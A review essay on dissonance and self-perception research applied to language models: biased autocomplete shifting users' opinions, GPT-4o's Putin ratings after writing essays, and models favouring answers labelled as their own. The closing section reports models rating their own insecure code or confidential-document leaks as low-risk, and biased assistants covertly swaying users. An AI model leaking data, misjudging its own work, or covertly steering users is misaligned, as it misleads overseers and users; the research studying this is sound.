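Essay experiments assign the writer a side, but writing software can nudge people towards one while they think they are expressing their own opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested sentences from OpenAI's GPT-3 whenever they paused briefly. Hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions began to follow the participant, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the last sentence. Both the participants' posts and their answers in a later survey moved towards the side that the suggestions favoured.

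Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 people and a better comparison, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who wrote with biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the software's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the software's arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

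A person who writes with a biased assistant thus seems to change their opinion more than one who only reads the same arguments. Authorship may not explain this, because about 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, and their opinions shifted too. The suggestions also appeared while people were working out what to say, whereas a list shown at the start is easy to skim. Williams-Ceci acknowledged that the experiments could not establish whether dissonance, self-perception or greater attention to one side's arguments caused the shifts.

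The second experiment measured people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking weeks before they wrote. Opinions again moved towards the bias, except among people who wrote alone. Telling people about the bias before or straight after they wrote made no difference, whereas the warning that Bensal and colleagues gave their models helped a little. The experiments with people measured only short-term changes, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

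The shift was about 12% of the length of the scale, roughly twice the 6% found in the 39 laboratories. The difference may be due more to the topics than to the software, since few students want higher fees but many people have no settled opinion about standardised tests.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They asked the model to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution. They then told it that an unrelated task would follow, and that it should ignore what it had just done and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. The model rated Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership, his impact on Russia, his handling of the economy and his vision.

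The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. Ratings were on average 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after an essay for Putin, at the mean (0.00) after the control essay and 1.03 below it after an essay against him. The researchers ran the three kinds of conversation in sets, on the same account and the same day, because the model's ratings of Putin had varied from day to day in pilot tests.

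The second study, with 900 conversations, also varied whether the model was told it had a choice. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model to write an essay. In the other half, they said it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful to them. Experimenters often word the choice this way for human participants. Each shift in the table below is the average rating minus the rating after the control essay in the same half of the study.

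| Essay | Average, no choice | Shift, no choice | Average, choice | Shift, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | +0.946 | 1.241 | +1.236 |
| Control | −0.100 | – | 0.005 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −0.813 | −1.081 | −1.086 |

When writers had no choice, the essay in Putin's favour moved the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations and the essay against him moved them by 0.81. When they had a choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09. So about three-quarters of the shift occurred without a choice, and offering a choice added the rest.

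When Lehr and colleagues compare the groups directly, choice seems to matter far more for essays in Putin's favour (*d* = 0.98) than for essays against him (*d* = 0.25). Most of this difference disappears when the 0.1 increase in ratings that the choice wording produced even after the essay on the normal distribution is subtracted. That increase made the effect look larger among essays for Putin and smaller among essays against him.

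A model given a choice might write better essays and so persuade itself more. To check this, the researchers had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the choice effect.

Lehr called the effects enormous by the standards of human research, and measured by Cohen's *d*, they are. When the model was given a choice, its ratings after writing for and against Putin differed by a *d* of 4.18, compared with 0.3 or less in the 39 laboratories that tested people. But *d* divides the difference between the average ratings by how much ratings vary within each group. Human ratings vary because people differ, while ratings from 150 conversations with one model vary only as much as its answers do, which is not very much. The same difference in average ratings therefore gives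 a larger *d* for the model than for people.

Comparing shifts on the original rating scales is fairer. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article from July 2025, reports that in the conversations with choice, the gap between the two essays was 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and 2 points for his impact on Russia. If the control essay fell about halfway between them, each essay moved the rating by about 0.75 to 1 point out of a possible 6, or 13 to 17% of the scale. That is two or three times the shift among students who argued for higher fees, who also had a personal reason to resist.

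The essays for and against Putin moved the model's ratings by similar amounts, and choice added about the same to both. This symmetry is hard to explain by dissonance. The theory applies when someone argues against their own view, and the two essays can be equally at odds with the model's view only if it starts out neutral. Otherwise, one essay should have produced dissonance and the other little or none.

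### Does it matter that the model wrote the essay?

Lehr and colleagues accept that an ordinary context effect, which they call a context window effect, may explain the shift without choice. They base their argument on the remaining quarter of the shift. The surrounding text alone, they say, would have the same effect whether or not the model had chosen the essay, so a model that responds to choice must have some functional counterpart of a self. They do not claim that the model is conscious, and they describe its behaviour as most likely an "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics.

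Jamie Cummins, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey disputed this in a letter to the same journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They treated the context window as a fact rather than a competing hypothesis, and the words that offer a choice are part of that window. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout often alter a model's answers in unexpected ways. On this view, it is not surprising that a prompt about free choice produces different ratings from one that gives an order, and the difference is not evidence of a self.

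They also repeated the first Putin study three times, sometimes having the model write the essay, as before, and sometimes having the user paste in a finished one. They ran it on the chat website, then through the API, and finally with the whole exchange in one block of text that labelled each part as the model's or the user's. In all three, the model's ratings of Putin followed the slant of the essay, whether the model or the user had supplied it.

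The letter convincingly explains most of the effect. The ratings also move when a user wrote the essay, so the model need not have argued for anything. But they could still have moved further when the model wrote it, which would be an authorship effect. Cummins and colleagues repeated the first study but not the second, so their experiments did not test the choice effect. Their objection to it is a general argument about prompts.

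In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated the model as a person, since they had written of mimicry. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the claim about authorship. The most direct test of the dispute would vary both who wrote the essay and whether the model was offered a choice. If choice strengthened the effect of the model's own essay but not that of an essay the user pasted in, Cummins and colleagues would need more than models' general sensitivity to wording to explain the result. If choice strengthened both effects equally, the explanation would not require a self.

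All of these experiments concern the live route, since the essay was still in view when the ratings came. Suppose a client asks the coding agent to write a memo arguing that slow tests waste money. The agent would probably judge slow tests more harshly for the rest of that session, even if the client had written the memo instead. In a later session, the effect would depend largely on how a saved note describes the memo. A later reader could tell that the memo was commissioned from "Client asked me to make the case against slow tests", but not from "Made the case against slow tests".

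### Newer models

Lehr and colleagues collected their first conversations in October 2024, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since. Its successors may not behave the same way. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on a different human bias, in which people judge a suspect guiltier when the incriminating evidence comes last. Both models showed the bias, but it was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

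Models also differ in how easily conflicting evidence sways them. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) gave four models health claims and evidence against their answers, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. Lerman describes this as a form of cognitive dissonance, although the models were responding to other people's evidence and had not argued against themselves. Some models yielded far more readily than others, but none moved much towards a clearly false claim.

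This suggests the topic matters. Whether Putin has been a good leader is a judgement, and a model can change its rating by a point without stating anything false. An essay arguing that a vaccine contains microchips might have much less effect on what the model says next, and the same could be true of people. The essay experiments, with people and with GPT-4o, have mostly been about matters of opinion. Lehr's team confirmed the result with follow-up essays about two other national leaders, Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt.

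### A textbook effect without the people

According to the classic theory, most of the effect should depend on free choice. GPT-4o's ratings fit that prediction better than those of 3,822 students did. In the students' data, the same subtraction gives a shift of 0.53 points with free choice and 0.50 under instruction, so about 94% of the effect appeared without free choice, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from zero. For GPT-4o, about 75% of the effect appeared without free choice.

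Lehr and colleagues describe the human effect of arguing against one's views as well replicated. The main text of their January preprint cites the re-analysis by Pauer and colleagues, but not the failed replication whose data it used. The preprint's title used the term cognitive consistency, which Lehr and colleagues changed to cognitive dissonance when they published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025. They take the choice effect as evidence that the model has absorbed something deep about human psychology from human language. If people do not show the effect, however, the model can't have absorbed it from human behaviour.

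A model that shows the choice effect might instead have absorbed what people have written about it. Most psychology textbooks discuss dissonance theory, and decades of articles report that people who choose to write an essay change their minds more than people told to write one. Vaidis and colleagues published their contrary result only in 2024. A model trained on this text would have seen the effect reported thousands of times and the contrary result hardly ever. A prompt that repeats the wording of the classic experiments, down to the remark that one kind of essay would be more useful, might well lead the model to reproduce the expected result.

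Psychology textbooks may not be needed to explain the choice effect. Readers of news stories, novels and court reports learn that praise offered freely is more likely to be sincere than praise given under orders. A model that continues a text plausibly would apply this to the author of the essay in front of it and give the volunteer a warmer opinion of Putin. The inference is reasonable about any writer, so the model need not have any special relation to the text. One could test this by showing a model an essay by somebody else, saying either that the writer chose the side or that an employer imposed it, and asking how the writer would rate Putin. If the answers differed by about as much as GPT-4o's own ratings did, a general belief about writers would be enough to explain the choice effect. If a model that had read about a famous finding showed a comparable effect, even though the finding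 later failed to replicate in people, that would favour the textbook explanation.

Language models do not produce the effect in every setup, though. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), researchers built simulated participants around rival theories of attitude change, and a minimal version showed no attitude change in any condition. Much seems to depend on the simulation's design. This is a problem for using models in place of human participants to test which psychological effects are real, since a test of the choice effect on GPT-4o alone would have supported the textbook account.

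## Do people learn what they value by watching what they do?

Readers trust praise given freely more than praise written under orders. In 1967 the American psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that writers judge their own opinions in the same way. He argued that people who are unsure what they think work it out from what they have done. Bem called this self-perception theory and used it to explain the essay and boring-task experiments without assuming that anyone felt discomfort.

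### An observer of one's own conduct

*A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) quotes the two propositions from Bem's fullest statement of the theory, in 1972. The first is that people come to know their attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their outward behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they must rely on the same outward signs as an observer would. Because of the qualifiers "partly" and "to the extent that", the theory doesn't imply that someone who has loathed Putin for years needs to infer this from an essay they wrote.

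Suppose an observer reads in the coding agent's log that it skipped the slow tests and delivered the work in three hours. The agent may value speed over checking, or it may have had an outside reason to hurry. If the log contains no such reason, a preference for speed is the most likely explanation, and an agent reading its own log could reach that conclusion about itself in the same way. But if the log shows that the client offered double pay for delivery by five o'clock, the money explains the hurry, and the observer learns little about what the agent values.

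Bem did not express this in probabilities, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the observer starts with a 30% belief that the agent prefers speed. An agent with that preference would skip the slow tests on 80% of such jobs, and an agent without it on 20%. Seeing the agent skip the tests raises the probability to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. Now suppose that with double pay on offer, 90% of agents that prefer speed and 70% of the others would skip the tests. Seeing the agent skip them then raises the probability only to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 36%.

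Bem applied the same reasoning to the boring-task experiment. A person who calls a dull task fun for $20 has an obvious reason to say so, while a person who says it for $1 might mean it. In 1967 he described the experiment to students who had not taken part and asked them to guess how a participant felt about the task. They guessed that participants paid $1 had enjoyed it more than those paid $20, which is what the real participants had reported. Critics replied that Bem's students had not sat through the task and did not know how dull it was.

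### A pill that explains the discomfort

Because the two theories predict the same ratings in the classic experiments, researchers looked for a difference in what people feel before they give their ratings. In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) had 77 male first-year students write essays against their own opinions, with either a lot of choice or very little. The students had just taken a pill in what they thought was a separate experiment. The researchers told some that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects.

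Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those with more choice moved their opinions further towards the essay's position. The difference almost vanished among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and it grew among those who expected it to relax them. A student who blames the pill for feeling uneasy has no need to change his opinion, whereas one who feels uneasy despite a supposed relaxant has more reason to think the essay is the cause. Bem's theory doesn't easily explain this result, because an observer calmly inferring an attitude from an essay would have no use for information about a pill.

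Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, suggested that both theories are right, each for a different range of positions. They proposed that people who argue for a position they find acceptable, though not their favourite, infer their attitude from what they did, while people who argue for a position they reject feel dissonance. In their experiment, some participants could blame any discomfort on an outside cause. This removed the attitude change in those who had endorsed a position they rejected, but not in those who had endorsed an acceptable one, so discomfort was probably not the reason the second group changed.

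This division is plausible, but both experiments measured change by comparing people given a choice with people given little choice, and 39 laboratories failed to find that difference in 2024. The pill experiment was also small, with 77 students in six groups, or about 13 in each.

Reminding people of their earlier opinion seemed to offer another test. Dissonance theory predicts that a reminder will increase how much their opinion changes, because the contradiction becomes harder to ignore. Self-perception theory predicts a smaller change, because people who know their opinion don't need to infer it. But Greenwald (1975) argued that even such "crucial" tests could not decide between the theories. Martin Coesel and colleagues add that Bem never made clear what counts as an outward cue, which makes his theory hard to prove wrong.

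### When a reward replaces the interest

If people are less likely to infer that they like an activity when they have an outside reason for doing it, then rewarding them for something they already enjoy could make them think they enjoy it less. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon if they drew, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing.

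A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and watched who used them. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% of those who got no certificate and 18% of those who got one as a surprise. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Children who were promised a certificate could explain their drawing by the prize, but those who got a surprise certificate could not, because they hadn't expected it when they drew.

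The finding that rewards can reduce interest has held up better than the effect of choice on essay writers. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards generally reduced people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. Other researchers have argued that only certain kinds of reward reduce interest. Self-perception is one possible explanation, but Deci and Ryan prefer the explanation that rewards make people feel controlled.

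The client in the running example praised the agent's speed after the work was finished, as in the surprise condition. The agent did not yet know what this client liked, so by Bem's logic that first job is some evidence of what the agent prefers. Fast work on the next job for the same client would be weaker evidence, because the wish to please the client would be enough to explain it. The agent would therefore be wrong to count ten quick jobs for one client as ten separate pieces of evidence that it prefers speed.

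### When the record is false

Self-perception should go wrong if people are mistaken about what they did. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden misled people about their own choices. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. This failure is called choice blindness. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

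Preferences for faces are a matter of passing taste, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead. They used a paper survey that reversed some of people's answers after they had given them, then asked people to explain their answers. The reversals went unnoticed at least once in two for 69% of participants, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

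In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether giving people a false version of their own answers has a lasting effect on their attitudes. In the first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political proposals on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the ratings with each person, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the other half also explained it. Participants could correct any rating by pressing a button. They corrected 48% of the false ratings and accepted the rest, and were most likely to correct opinions that were both extreme and confident.

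| Share of ratings that had crossed the midpoint | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| False rating, accepted | 73% | 41% |
| False rating, corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Rating left alone | 11% | 12% |

The first row overstates the effect of the trick because people chose which false ratings to accept, probably those on which their opinions were weakest. The software chose at random which ratings to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered ratings with all the others. By that comparison, the false feedback moved opinions by 12.8 points after a few minutes and by about 4.6 points after a week. The lasting change is real but modest, and an earlier study using faces found none after a week.

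Giving reasons made the change larger. People who accepted a false rating and only read it out moved about 17 points further than people who corrected theirs, and those who also explained it moved nearly 10 points further still. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Self-perception could account for the first shift, since people took the false rating as evidence of their own view. The extra shift looks more like self-persuasion, since the people who explained the rating had thought of arguments for it.

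Which arguments people consider probably matters too. In *Maintenance and Decay of Past Behavior Influences*, Albarracín and McNatt (2005) gave people false feedback about their own behaviour. The effect lasted when people then looked for thoughts that fitted the feedback, and faded when the researchers made them consider the behaviour's possible bad results. An agent that finds "I value speed over checking" in its notes and adds three reasons for it may be doing something similar to the people in Lund, and a harness could prompt it for three drawbacks instead.

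In another experiment, Albarracin and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*, led participants to believe that they had unknowingly expressed support for or opposition to comprehensive exams, so they had no memory that could contradict the feedback. This belief often influenced whether they chose to repeat the behaviour. Part of the influence came from new thoughts about what such exams would lead to, and from the attitude they based on those thoughts. An agent that reads its own notes is in much the same position when it opens a file about last week's work, except that its file is usually accurate.

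### Choosing without remembering

People with anterograde amnesia, who form few or no new memories they can consciously recall, are the closest human comparison to an agent without its notes. Psychologists have tested them with the free-choice experiment, in which people rate several things, choose between two they like about equally, and rate everything again. People usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

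Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*, tested 12 patients with amnesia and a comparison group of 12 people of similar age and education. Each person ranked 15 art prints, chose between two pairs of them to hang at home, and then ranked the prints again. The gap between the chosen and rejected pairs widened by 2.33 places among the patients and by 1.98 in the comparison group. The patients did not remember their choices. When they correctly recognised a print from the choice, they could say whether they had chosen it only 44% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 91% for the comparison group.

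Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes can adjust to their behaviour automatically. They considered this a problem for both theories, because a person who infers an attitude from an action must remember the action. They also allowed that the patients' preferences might have changed as they chose, while they still had the choice in mind.

Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018), a group of neurologists and neuroscientists in Paris, disagree. In *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance*, they point to a statistical flaw in the older free-choice studies. Suppose someone rates Rio and Athens 5 out of 8 each but slightly prefers Rio, so that its first rating was a little too low. They will probably choose Rio, and their second rating will probably be closer to their real preference. The choice then seems to have made them like Rio more, although their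 taste hasn't changed. To measure this effect, researchers can have people rate other items twice before choosing between them, so that the choice cannot have caused any gap that opens up between those items' ratings.

With this control in place, the Paris group found that people's preferences changed only for choices they remembered, and that amnesic patients showed no change for choices they had forgotten. In the 2018 experiment, people rated holiday destinations, and those who had seen neutral quotations again changed their preferences only for choices they remembered. People who had seen invented quotations praising contradiction, one of them attributed to Socrates, showed no such change.

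The Paris experiments are better controlled than the 2001 study, which does not control for the flaw. Its baseline of prints without a choice does not help, because the flaw arises from the choosing. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to remember a choice, and people may best remember the choices they cared about. On balance, the change in preference seems to need some memory of the choice, although so few patients have taken part that one good new study could change this conclusion.

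If Lieberman and colleagues are right, a person's brain can keep a preference after losing the record of how it arose, which a language model with fixed weights can't do. If the Paris group is right, people need that record, and a note provides one. In that case a note-reading agent is closer to a healthy person than to a patient with amnesia, though it reads about its choice instead of remembering it.

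### Three theories written as procedures

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities turned the theories into steps for a language model to follow. The model, Gemma 2, played participants with invented life histories. At each point in the experiment, it answered a fixed series of questions about the participant it was playing, and each answer became part of the text it read next.

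A participant built on Festinger's theory listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for contradictions between them and its behaviour, drafted three ways out and saved the most plausible one as a thought. Another version followed Elliot Aronson, who held that people are troubled mainly by actions that threaten their view of themselves as moral and competent. The version based on Bem listed no attitudes at all. It summarised what the participant had just been doing and answered three questions:

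- "What kind of person am I?"
- "What kind of situation is this?"
- "What would a person like myself do in a situation like this?"

Bem had never specified a procedure, so the researchers borrowed these questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. Only the first two come close to Bem's theory. Answering the third means reasoning from character to conduct, the reverse of what Bem described.

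The researchers put each version through three classic experiments, with 50 simulations per condition. The first was the free-choice experiment with consumer goods, in which the two items were either close in appeal (a hard choice) or far apart (an easy one). The second was Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. In the third, participants learned that they had to eat a dead earthworm, waited beside it for ten minutes, and then heard that they could measure it instead. In the original earthworm experiment, 80% ate it anyway. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model without any of the added steps.

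| | People, original study | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of dull task (−5 to +5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
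| Enjoyment, no payment and no lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm after a free choice | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The Bem version matched people's ratings of the dull task closely and ate the worm even more often than they did. The plain model never ate the worm and hardly revalued the goods. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* says it showed no attitude change in any condition, but the enjoyment ratings do not fully support this. The plain model rated the dull task about 0.8 points higher after agreeing to praise it for $5, and about 0.9 points higher for $200, than when nobody had asked it to lie. It did not respond to the size of the payment as people did, but its ratings moved toward what its character had agreed to say, much as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the view in the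 essay.

These results took a lot of manual tuning. At first the simulated participants treated the dull task as a meditation exercise, distrusted the manufacturers, and objected to the ethics of the worm experiment, in one case citing the rules of research ethics boards. The researchers therefore inserted memories in which the character found the task "tedious and somewhat boring", considered $5 a very small amount, and had no ethical concerns about the study. They kept adjusting until each version reproduced the known effects.

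A simulation tuned to give the expected answer is not independent evidence that the theory is true. It shows that the procedure can produce the pattern in a suitable setting. All three procedures did, so the results don't favour any of the theories, which is roughly the problem Greenwald raised half a century earlier. The researchers present the work as a way to find out what the theories leave unspecified. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024. Stronger models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and might go through similar steps without instructions.

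### The agent as its own outside observer

Bem's conditions fit a note-reading agent better than they fit most people. People often have a memory or feeling to check an inference against, but an agent starting a session has no internal record of last week's job. A colleague who read the same file would know as much about that job as the agent does. Self-perception is also easier to attribute to a machine than dissonance, because it requires inference but not discomfort.

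The fit is incomplete because a model's weights already give it leanings. A model trained to test its code leans towards care before it reads any notes. By analogy with Fazio and colleagues' proposal, a note should shift the agent most where its existing leaning is weak and the note describes something it would accept anyway. The agent may accept "I value speed over checking" but would probably resist "I value hiding failed tests from the client." This is a guess from research on people, but it is easy to test.

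Self-perception theory fits identity files less well than work logs. Bem's observer infers attitudes from behaviour, and a description of an agent's character is not behaviour, especially if a developer wrote it. Martin Coesel and colleagues raise the same objection about the Proteus effect, in which people act in keeping with the appearance of their character in a virtual world. People with tall characters, for example, drive harder bargains. Researchers often explain the effect by self-perception, but being tall isn't behaviour. The average effect is small to medium (*r* = 0.24).

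Being the character seems to matter. In one experiment, people who saw their attractive character in a virtual mirror later picked more attractive dating partners than people with unattractive characters did. Among people who only watched a video of the character, its attractiveness had no such effect. Both groups saw the same characters, so the effect must have come from something about taking the character as oneself.

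An agent can infer its values from its behavior, as Bem describes, either at the end of a job or in a later session. If it ends the job by writing "I value speed over checking", it draws the inference while it can still see the log, and the next session receives the conclusion instead of drawing its own. If it instead writes "Skipped the slow tests; client had offered double pay for delivery by five", the later session can draw the inference and take the payment into account.

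If an agent that reads about the double pay runs the slow tests on its next job, and an agent that reads only "Skipped the slow tests" does not, the difference would look like Bem's discounting. But the first agent may only have noticed that nobody is offering double pay this time, which requires no view of itself. A value, unlike a habit of skipping tests, should also affect other choices. A better measure is whether the agent that read the shorter note also hurries through unrelated work, such as checking the figures in a report, and whether mentioning the money prevents that.

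## Does it matter to a language model whether it wrote the text it is reading?

A note such as "I value speed over checking" counts as self-persuasion only if it has an authorship effect, meaning that it influences the coding agent more than the same words would under someone else's name. There are three cases to compare: the agent wrote the note, which is labelled "you wrote this"; another agent wrote and signed it; or someone else wrote it and falsely labelled it "you wrote this".

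### How far text by others moves a model

Text can change a model's answers a good deal even when nobody presents it as the model's own. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled up the context window, and then asked the question again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model support or oppose a statement, and behaviour by having it choose an action that implied a side. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might not pick a vegan restaurant.

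Two of the tasks involved an opponent. In debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question, and in persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince the other. In the other two tasks, the model either read long documents with a political slant or researched the subject on the web and gathered notes, with no one trying to change its mind. It then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated beliefs that shifted, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

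| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
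| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated view far more often than its choice of action. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action more often than its stated view. A questionnaire can therefore overstate or understate a change in behaviour, depending on the model.

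Measuring too early can also miss part of the change. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated views within the first few rounds of persuasion, but their actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. With conservative texts, the shift in stated beliefs generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive texts it mostly came early.

Geng and colleagues did not vary authorship, but the models wrote half of each debate and part of their research notes, so some of the text in their context windows was their own. In all six models, stated beliefs shifted less after research than after reading. This does not suggest that a model's own notes influence it more than other text does, although the models also read different material in the two tasks.

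### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, varied authorship directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then repeated the question in a second prompt, which either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from an invented model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was missing.

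The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted that answer, it changed in 39.2% of cases with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When there was no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see.

The researchers then told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. It now changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing another model's answer had practically no effect. Seeing its own answer had made it about 20 percentage points less likely to change its mind, and nearly all of that drop was due to authorship. Style cannot explain the drop, because each answer was a single letter.

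Simple copying does not explain it either, because the model was still using the question. In a task where it had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own.

Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who finds her old answer might reasonably assume that she had a good reason for it. Gemma didn't have this reason to be more confident, because the same weights had produced the answer from the same question. When Gemma was shown neither its answer nor any advice, its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

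In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether it matters who a model is told gave an earlier answer. They had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas, which have no right answer, from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They then asked again, this time including a rating the model had not preferred and presenting it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it now gave that rating a higher probability than its original favourite.

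GPT-4o committed to a rating in 91% of cases when it was presented as the model's own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer, though all five still favoured the answer presented as their own. GPT-5.4 committed to its supposed own answer only 5 percentage points more often than to another AI's, and the widest gap was 27 points, in Qwen-3.7-Max.

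Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test with 20 dilemmas and four models, the researchers varied "Note that" and "your" separately in the phrase "Note that your previous answer was". Across the models, removing "your" reduced commitment, but removing "Note that" made no reliable difference. Qwen-3.7-Max committed in 35.8% of cases with "your" alone and in 10.0% with neither part. GPT-4o needed both parts to show the full effect, and GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to either.

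Wang and Koch also challenged the models that had committed to the planted rating, using an argument for the models' original rating. Most models gave up the planted rating in more than half of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 47%. GPT-4o kept the rating just as often when it had been presented as someone else's answer as when it had been presented as its own. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that a model defends a position once it has adopted it, however it came to adopt it. But the challenge also repeated the planted rating, so the models may only have been reacting to it a second time. GPT-4o had also committed to the rating far more often when it was presented as its own, so the comparison is between a large group of cases and a small group in which the model was more easily swayed.

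### Going easy on one's own work

Agents also have to judge work they have already done. When Khullar and colleagues put a model's own code into its earlier turn, the model's ratings became less useful as well as more generous. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same response, mainly because ratings of faulty patches went up.

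Models can judge their own actions more leniently, sometimes with serious consequences. In one test, models that had followed hidden instructions to write insecure code were five times as likely to approve it when they judged it as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

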